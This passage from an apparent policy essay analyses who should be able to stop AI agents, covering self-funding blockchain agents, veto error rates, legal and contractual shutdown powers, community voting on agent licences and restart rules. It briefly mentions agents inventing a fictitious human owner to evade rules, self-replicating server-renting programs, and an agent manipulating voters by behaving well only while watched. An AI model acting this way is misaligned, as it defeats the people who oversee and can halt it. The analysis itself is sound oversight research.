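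That claim needs some caution, partly because it comes from a work of speculative design. An agent's token holders voted on what its children would be like, and investors could presumably end an agent by selling. A sealed processor stops the machine's owner from reading the agent's key, but the owner can still unplug the machine.

Other working systems left people with more control than their descriptions suggest. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose sealed credentials prevented its developers from acting as the agent during its run. But the design included a timed release of those credentials, and the social network X could presumably have suspended the agent's account at any point.

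The Automaton, a template for self-funding agents, appeared in February 2026. Its pseudonymous creator, Sigil, advertises it as "No human operator required". According to Bankless, the agent's main loop stops when its wallet is empty. CryptoRank reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that it ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could therefore have cut off a model it supplied. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his wider complaint that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world.

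*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. A wallet lets an agent spend money, but the agent still depends on whoever runs its model and servers. An agent that used downloaded weights would be outside the developer's control, though it would still need a computer.

Some designs haven't yet operated in the real world. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent servers and copy themselves without further human help, but tests them on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) present a fictional standard, dated 2035, that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and an heir. They show how an agent might get around it by inventing a human owner.

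Public registries give the best measure of how many blockchain agents exist, but most registrations appear to be empty. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. About 12,000 had a valid file and a working service address (3%, 4% and 15% of registrations on the three blockchains). *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found usable descriptions for 72 of the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. Even agents with working registrations may have someone who can switch them off, since each registration belongs to a wallet that a person may control.

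Creators also have a financial reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues expect agents that share their earnings with a creator to appear before fully independent ones. If the agent and its creator share a wallet, the creator can withdraw the money so that the agent can't pay its bills.

If someone built a fully independent agent, stopping it could disrupt many other people. Hu and Fangting cite The DAO, a program on Ethereum that went wrong in 2016. Halting it took a disputed change to the entire network. They expect outsiders to contain independent agents instead, for example by having the companies behind dollar-linked cryptocurrencies freeze the agents' funds. But an agent that can't pay is only dormant, and anyone who sent it money years later might restart it.

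## Comparing ways to distribute stop authority

Few agents are that independent. Several people and companies could each block an ordinary business agent's actions. Giving one more of them a veto may prevent some harm, but that party will also block some harmless actions.

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's 1986 economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compares organisations that need every evaluator's approval for a project with organisations that need only one. Requiring every approval lets fewer bad projects through but turns down more good ones. Similarly, letting any of several parties block an AI agent prevents more harmful actions but also stops more useful ones.

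### When another veto is worth having

Suppose four parties check each of an agent's actions, and any one of them can block it. Each blocks 60% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they let through 2.6% of harmful actions (0.4<sup>4</sup>) and block 18.5% of harmless ones (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>).

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes. Another veto is worth adding if the harm it should prevent exceeds the benefit it should destroy:

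*p* × *L* × *m* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *G* × *r* × *f*

On the left, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *m* the share of harmful actions that the existing vetoes miss, and *c* the share of those that the new veto catches. On the right, *G* is the gain from a harmless action, *r* the share of harmless actions that reach the new veto, and *f* the share of those that it blocks.

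Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $10,000, while each harmless action brings in $10. For every 1,000 actions, the four vetoes then add the following:

| Veto | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 | 999 × 0.05 × $10 = $500 | +$5,500 |
| Second | 0.4 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $2,400 | 999 × 0.95 × 0.05 × $10 = $475 | +$1,925 |
| Third | 0.4<sup>2</sup> × 0.6 × $10,000 = $960 | 999 × 0.95<sup>2</sup> × 0.05 × $10 = $451 | +$509 |
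| Fourth | 0.4<sup>3</sup> × 0.6 × $10,000 = $384 | 999 × 0.95<sup>3</sup> × 0.05 × $10 = $428 | −$44 |

The fourth veto is not worth adding, and the third is worth adding only if each check costs less than 56 cents, because about 900 of the 1,000 actions reach it. At that limit, a reviewer paid $30 an hour would have a little over a minute for each action.

The result depends on how much a mistaken stop costs. A blocked refund is usually only delayed. If a block destroyed only half the value of a harmless action, the fourth veto would cost $214 and be worth having. A company that wants more checks can therefore start by making mistaken stops easier to reverse.

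The calculation also assumes that people check just as carefully when others are checking too, which is doubtful. If adding a fourth party led all four to catch 50% of harmful actions instead of 60%, 6.25% would get through, compared with 6.4% for three parties that each catch 60%. False alarms can also make people less careful. Perez describes a 2014 chemical release that killed four workers at a DuPont plant. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the operators put them down to a familiar, long-standing fault.

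A company could instead require two objections out of three to block an action. With the same error rates, this rule catches 64.8% of harmful actions and blocks only 0.7% of harmless ones. If each harmful action costs $10,000, three separate vetoes still do better because they catch far more of the harmful actions. At $1,000 each, the separate vetoes would lose $489 per 1,000 actions, while the two-objection rule would gain $576. The two-objection rule is slower because at least two people have to review the action, so it is better suited to decisions such as suspending a hiring agent than to payments that leave within seconds.

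### Vetoes that share a blind spot

If all four parties make the same errors, the last three add nothing, and 40% of harmful actions pass. The result is worse if the parties miss the same harmful actions but raise different false alarms, because 40% of harmful actions still pass and the parties block 18.5% of harmless ones.

The refund agent's mistake on Saturday evening comes close to this. The developer's classifier, the integrator's £200 limit and a clerk reading a bare approval prompt would all let the same refund through, because none of them uses the purchase date. The payment company can see that date, so it would make a better second veto even if it were less careful than the others. In the example above, a second veto is worth adding if it catches at least 12% of what the first one missed, however badly it does on everything else.

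Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that people and classifiers share blind spots. Its classifier missed about 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People had blocked only six of those 116, or 5%, although they blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A company considering adding a human reviewer behind a classifier should therefore test the reviewer on the commands the classifier misses, because the reviewer's overall record will overstate how many of those they catch.

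### The right to decide and the power to decide

A veto in someone's job description may not give that person much influence. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *Formal authority* is the right to make a decision, and *real authority* is effective control over it, which depends largely on information. In their model, a manager and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. A manager who learns enough chooses for herself. Otherwise, she usually accepts the subordinate's recommendation if their interests are similar enough, because choosing blindly could turn out worse.

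The shop's finance manager has formal authority over the payment key, but the integrator wrote the rule for when the manager is alerted. If the rule covers only refunds above £500, the integrator has in effect decided that a run of wrong £60 refunds will continue. Likewise, a user who approves whatever an agent proposes still has the right to refuse but no longer controls what the agent does.

Aghion and Tirole also found a reason to hand over the right to decide. A subordinate whose boss can't overrule them has more reason to investigate, though the boss loses some control. A clerk who may pause the agent has much more reason to check purchase dates than one who may only report a concern and expects the manager to ignore it.

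The law sometimes separates the power to recommend a shutdown from the power to order one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. That makes sense in a refinery, where an abrupt shutdown can cause an explosion. The clerk's pause control doesn't need that limit, because pausing a refund agent is much less dangerous.

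People who can only ask for a stop need to know that someone has heard them. Perez recounts a 2013 incident at Holland Park station in London, when smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

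A different approach comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to avoid it.

The PocketOS case points to Railway as the party to hold stop authority, because it protected all its customers at once when it extended its deletion delay to its API. Without that change, every customer would have had to find each of its tokens and work out what that token could delete.

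Responsibility for stopping wrong refunds is harder to assign. A payment company could hold all refunds on old purchases at little cost, but it doesn't know about the shop's holiday extension, so it would also delay valid ones. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test for this kind of problem by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For refunds, that is the shop, even if another party could stop them at lower cost.

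Whom the law makes responsible for stopping a system matters less when the parties have a contract, because they can pay whoever is better at the job to do it. The shop, for example, can pay the integrator to watch for ineligible refunds at weekends. A job applicant can't make a similar deal with the company that built a hiring agent, so when a system affects outsiders, the law's choice usually determines who has a reason to act.

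### Contracts, technical controls and law

A party can get the power to stop an agent from a contract, a technical control or the law, and each source has a different weakness.

| | Contract | Technical control | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Minutes if the other side cooperates, months if it refuses and the case goes to court | Seconds or less once something triggers it | Hours for an emergency order, weeks or months for an ordinary procedure |
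| **Reach** | The companies that signed it | Systems connected to the control | Everyone in the jurisdiction, including companies with no contract, but not copies abroad |
| **Precision** | As narrow as the parties make it, though standard terms are broad | Down to one action, if someone has built that control | Often a whole product or class of products |
| **Proof that the stop worked** | An audit, if the contract allows one, or the other side's word | A test, such as checking that a revoked key fails | An inspection or a sworn statement |
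| **Scope for abuse** | A supplier can cut off a rival or a weaker customer | An attacker or impostor can trigger it or disable it | Officials can use it for political ends |

It is hard to prove that any of the three has worked, especially a legal order to destroy something. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent, to delete the resulting models. Perez points out that an outsider can't readily confirm such a deletion, because someone can copy a model's weights quickly and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The commission relied on a statement from the company, sworn under penalty of perjury. A technical stop is easier to test, but the test covers only the part that someone stopped, so confirming that an agent's payment key is rejected doesn't show that the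 agent has stopped emailing customers.

Attackers also target technical controls. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. For the same reason, neither an AI agent nor anyone who takes it over should be able to change the program that enforces the agent's stop.

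Legal stops tend to be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. Officials then replaced the order with another that had the same effect.

The three work best together because their weaknesses differ. For the refund agent, the contract can settle who may order a halt, and a separate payment key makes the halt possible. A law is hardly needed, since the shop bears most of the loss and can choose another supplier. Applicants rejected by a hiring agent can neither set terms by contract nor control a key, which is a good reason for the law to require a way to stop that agent.

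### More duties for developers, or for whoever has control

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on research by the nonprofit The Future Society, proposes giving developers the largest share of the work. Staes-Polet (2025) says that everyone in the supply chain needs duties, but that developers have a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. To identify risks, for example, a developer would map the broad ways its model could cause harm, while a deployer might only have to fill in a form.

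This argument is convincing for faults that are the same everywhere. Gardhouse and colleagues note that safeguards in the model prevent prohibited content more reliably than overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. But they point out that developers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. A developer with stricter duties would still know nothing about the shop's holiday extension. It might respond by blocking more refunds of every kind, and a mistake in its rule would then affect every customer at once.

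Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, object to fixed roles. They argue that AI products now combine models and services in ways that the AI Act's chain of developer, provider and deployer doesn't capture. They accept that one company should take the lead before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. Under their proposal, every company in the chain would afterwards have to share the information others need and help resolve incidents quickly. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, but the paper's conclusion doesn't obviously favour either of them, since it identifies cloud and model platforms as influential companies that the Act barely covers.

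The paper's recommendations are more about cooperation than stopping. A natural extension would be to base each party's duty to stop a system on how much of it that party actually controls. Gardhouse and colleagues give a reason for this when they warn that risk management suffers if responsibility is separated from practical control, as it was when American software companies pushed security work onto their users. Under this rule, when a recruitment firm turned the office assistant into a hiring tool, the assistant's developer would have had to shut off that use if the firm or an authority asked.

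If the law assigned the duty to stop an AI system based only on existing control, companies could often avoid the duty by choosing to have less control. An integrator could decline to build a remote shutdown, and a developer could publish its weights. The law would also have to require companies to keep a working stop wherever they could reasonably build one.

### Many switches and one decision

Perez's proposal would require each party that controls a place where someone could halt an agent to maintain a stop there and use it when ordered. Before deployment, the parties would agree on a shutdown plan that binds them all. In an emergency, a government agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's tool calls to interrupt a specified activity if necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.

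Adding switches leads to more wrongful stops only if each switch has its own decision-maker. Suppose one person decides when to halt the agent, and any of three mechanisms can carry out the order. If each mechanism fails independently 10% of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts, and the extra mechanisms add no false alarms. The shop can therefore have several ways to cut off payments without giving more people the right to do it.

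A complete halt is less likely to succeed when it needs every mechanism to work. If three mechanisms each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three work only 73% of the time. Revoking the payment key is enough to stop new refunds, but stopping the emails, the queue and any sub-agents may require three companies to act, which is the best argument for a joint plan with regular drills.

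A plan also has to specify how each stop affects the others. Perez describes the 2013 train disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had parked the train on a slope with too few hand brakes set, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurised. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, destroying its centre and killing 47 people. Similarly, a host that cuts off an agent's server might also shut down the program holding back the agent's pending payments.

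Voluntary cooperation isn't a dependable substitute for binding plans and drills. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". But requiring plans and drills at every company would be expensive, and a small integrator whose agent sorts email shouldn't need them. The requirement makes most sense for agents that can move a lot of money, control equipment or affect people outside the contract.

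### Giving affected people a vote

All of these proposals leave the decision with companies or officials. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, describe a system in which the people an agent affects decide together whether it may run. Suppose a city uses an agent to allocate electricity. In each period, verified residents put money behind either running the agent or halting it. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

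*S* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + √*c*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Under the formula, broad support counts for more than wealth. If five residents each put 4 units behind the agent, their side scores (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100. One opponent who puts in 36 units scores 36, so the agent runs, even though the opponent put in more than the five supporters combined. The supporters must also reach a minimum score and win by a set margin.

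If the agent wins the vote, its chips receive a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing, and the agent stops when the licence runs out. An independently set safety limit overrides any vote. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority, so the residents govern only as long as the keyholder follows the result.

The emphasis on breadth can disadvantage a small group that suffers badly. If 100 residents each contribute 1 unit for a minor convenience, their side scores 10,000. Ten residents who face serious harm would need to contribute 100 units each to match that score. If they lost, their money would pay for running and overseeing the agent they had opposed, and they would get compensation only if an adjudicator confirmed the harm.

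The design is also too slow for an emergency because the vote takes effect only at the end of each period. Chandra and colleagues rule it out for consumer chatbots, personal assistants, weapons and anything that could cause irreversible harm. They think it suits defined communities and agents with reversible, measurable effects. The main problem they haven't solved is that a capable agent might manipulate voters, for example by behaving well only while its reputation is at stake.

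Perez's proposal is the best of the four for dealing with an agent that is currently causing harm, because it gives someone the authority to stop it and ensures that the switches exist. A vote is better suited to deciding whether a shared agent should continue. It suits the hiring agent poorly, because the applicants compete with one another and soon move on. Pooling their complaints until there are enough to trigger a review would be more practical.

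### Who should pay for a wrongful stop

People who must pay for a mistaken stop will hesitate to make one, while people who pay nothing may stop the system too often. Suppose a clerk can pause an AI agent, there is a 10% chance that the agent is making a £5,000 mistake, and a needless pause would cost £200. The clerk should pause it, because the expected saving of £500 exceeds the expected cost of £180. But a clerk who would be blamed for losing £200 and get no credit for saving £5,000 has good reason to do nothing.

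A party will make the right choice about stopping an AI system if it bears the same percentage of the loss from harm it fails to stop and of the loss from its wrongful suspensions. A developer that paid a tenth of each would weigh them just as if it paid for both in full. Present contracts don't achieve this, because a developer pays almost nothing in damages for a wrongful suspension. A modest payment for each one, such as a multiple of the fees for the lost days, would correct some of this imbalance without making the developer afraid to suspend a system.

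For individuals, the easiest way to keep the shares equal is to set both to zero. Employees should pay nothing for an honest mistake and face a penalty only for deliberate misuse. Railways have long worked this way. In 1933, alarm handles on British trains carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and activating an emergency system without reasonable cause is still an offence. One British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, but hiding the control to prevent misuse can be worse. Washington's transit authority kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

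The proposals contain less about compensating whoever was stopped. In the design by Chandra and colleagues, the deployer posts a bond that goes to objectors if the agent harms them, but nothing repays the deployer if residents halt a harmless agent. They limit the deployer's loss by making a halt a pause with a review instead of an instant shutdown.

Governments can cause the largest losses when they order a halt. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so a halt's effects can outlast it. Having to pay compensation from public funds would make officials consider those effects, but it might deter an agency with a small budget from acting against a large company. Fast review seems a better first protection. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down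 a model after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force during the review.

Customers also need protection when an AI system is stopped, whether or not the stop was justified. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep providing a defined minimum of service without the system, such as treating emergencies or authorising payments. Every stop, including a mistaken one, would then be less disruptive, which would make it easier to order one in time.

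### Who may restart the system

A restart rule can undo a veto. Suppose one party blocks an action and a second, equally fallible party is allowed to release it on its own judgement. The action then stays blocked only if both object, so 64% of harmful actions go through, compared with 40% under the first veto alone. Restarting a system should therefore require something new, such as a fix or a test result, rather than just a different opinion.

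Most stops in the earlier example should still be lifted quickly. With one harmful action in 1,000, the first veto blocks about 83 harmless actions for every harmful one. A simple check, such as looking up the purchase date, could clear nearly all of these stops within minutes.

Aviation has the best-developed rules for larger restarts. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. In November 2020, they allowed each aircraft to fly again once it had received a specified software change and other corrections. In 2013, they had grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines modified its batteries. Both orders required evidence that the danger was gone, but did not set a return date or make airlines wait for the accident investigation to finish.

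Perez would apply this approach to AI by having each emergency order state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. The company that loses money while the system is off will usually do the repair, but someone else should certify that the conditions are met. At the shop, the integrator could fix the date rule, and the finance manager could restart the agent after it had handled fifty old cases correctly, including some from the holiday period. The agent could at first handle only refunds under £50, much as Anthropic's models came back in stages after the June withdrawal.

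Chandra and colleagues make restarting harder in a different way, by requiring a wider margin of support to restart a halted agent than to keep a running one going. If restarting required a margin of 50 and continuing required 20, a running agent with a margin of 30 could continue, but a halted one would stay off until its margin reached 50. This prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever a few people change their minds.

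Someone also has to choose what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under Perez's proposal, an emergency order expires unless officials renew it, so the system may run again. Under the licensing scheme, the agent's permission expires unless the community renews it, so the agent stops. An expiring order is safer where people depend on the service and officials might abuse their power or forget to lift the order. Expiring permission is better for an agent that could do irreversible damage.
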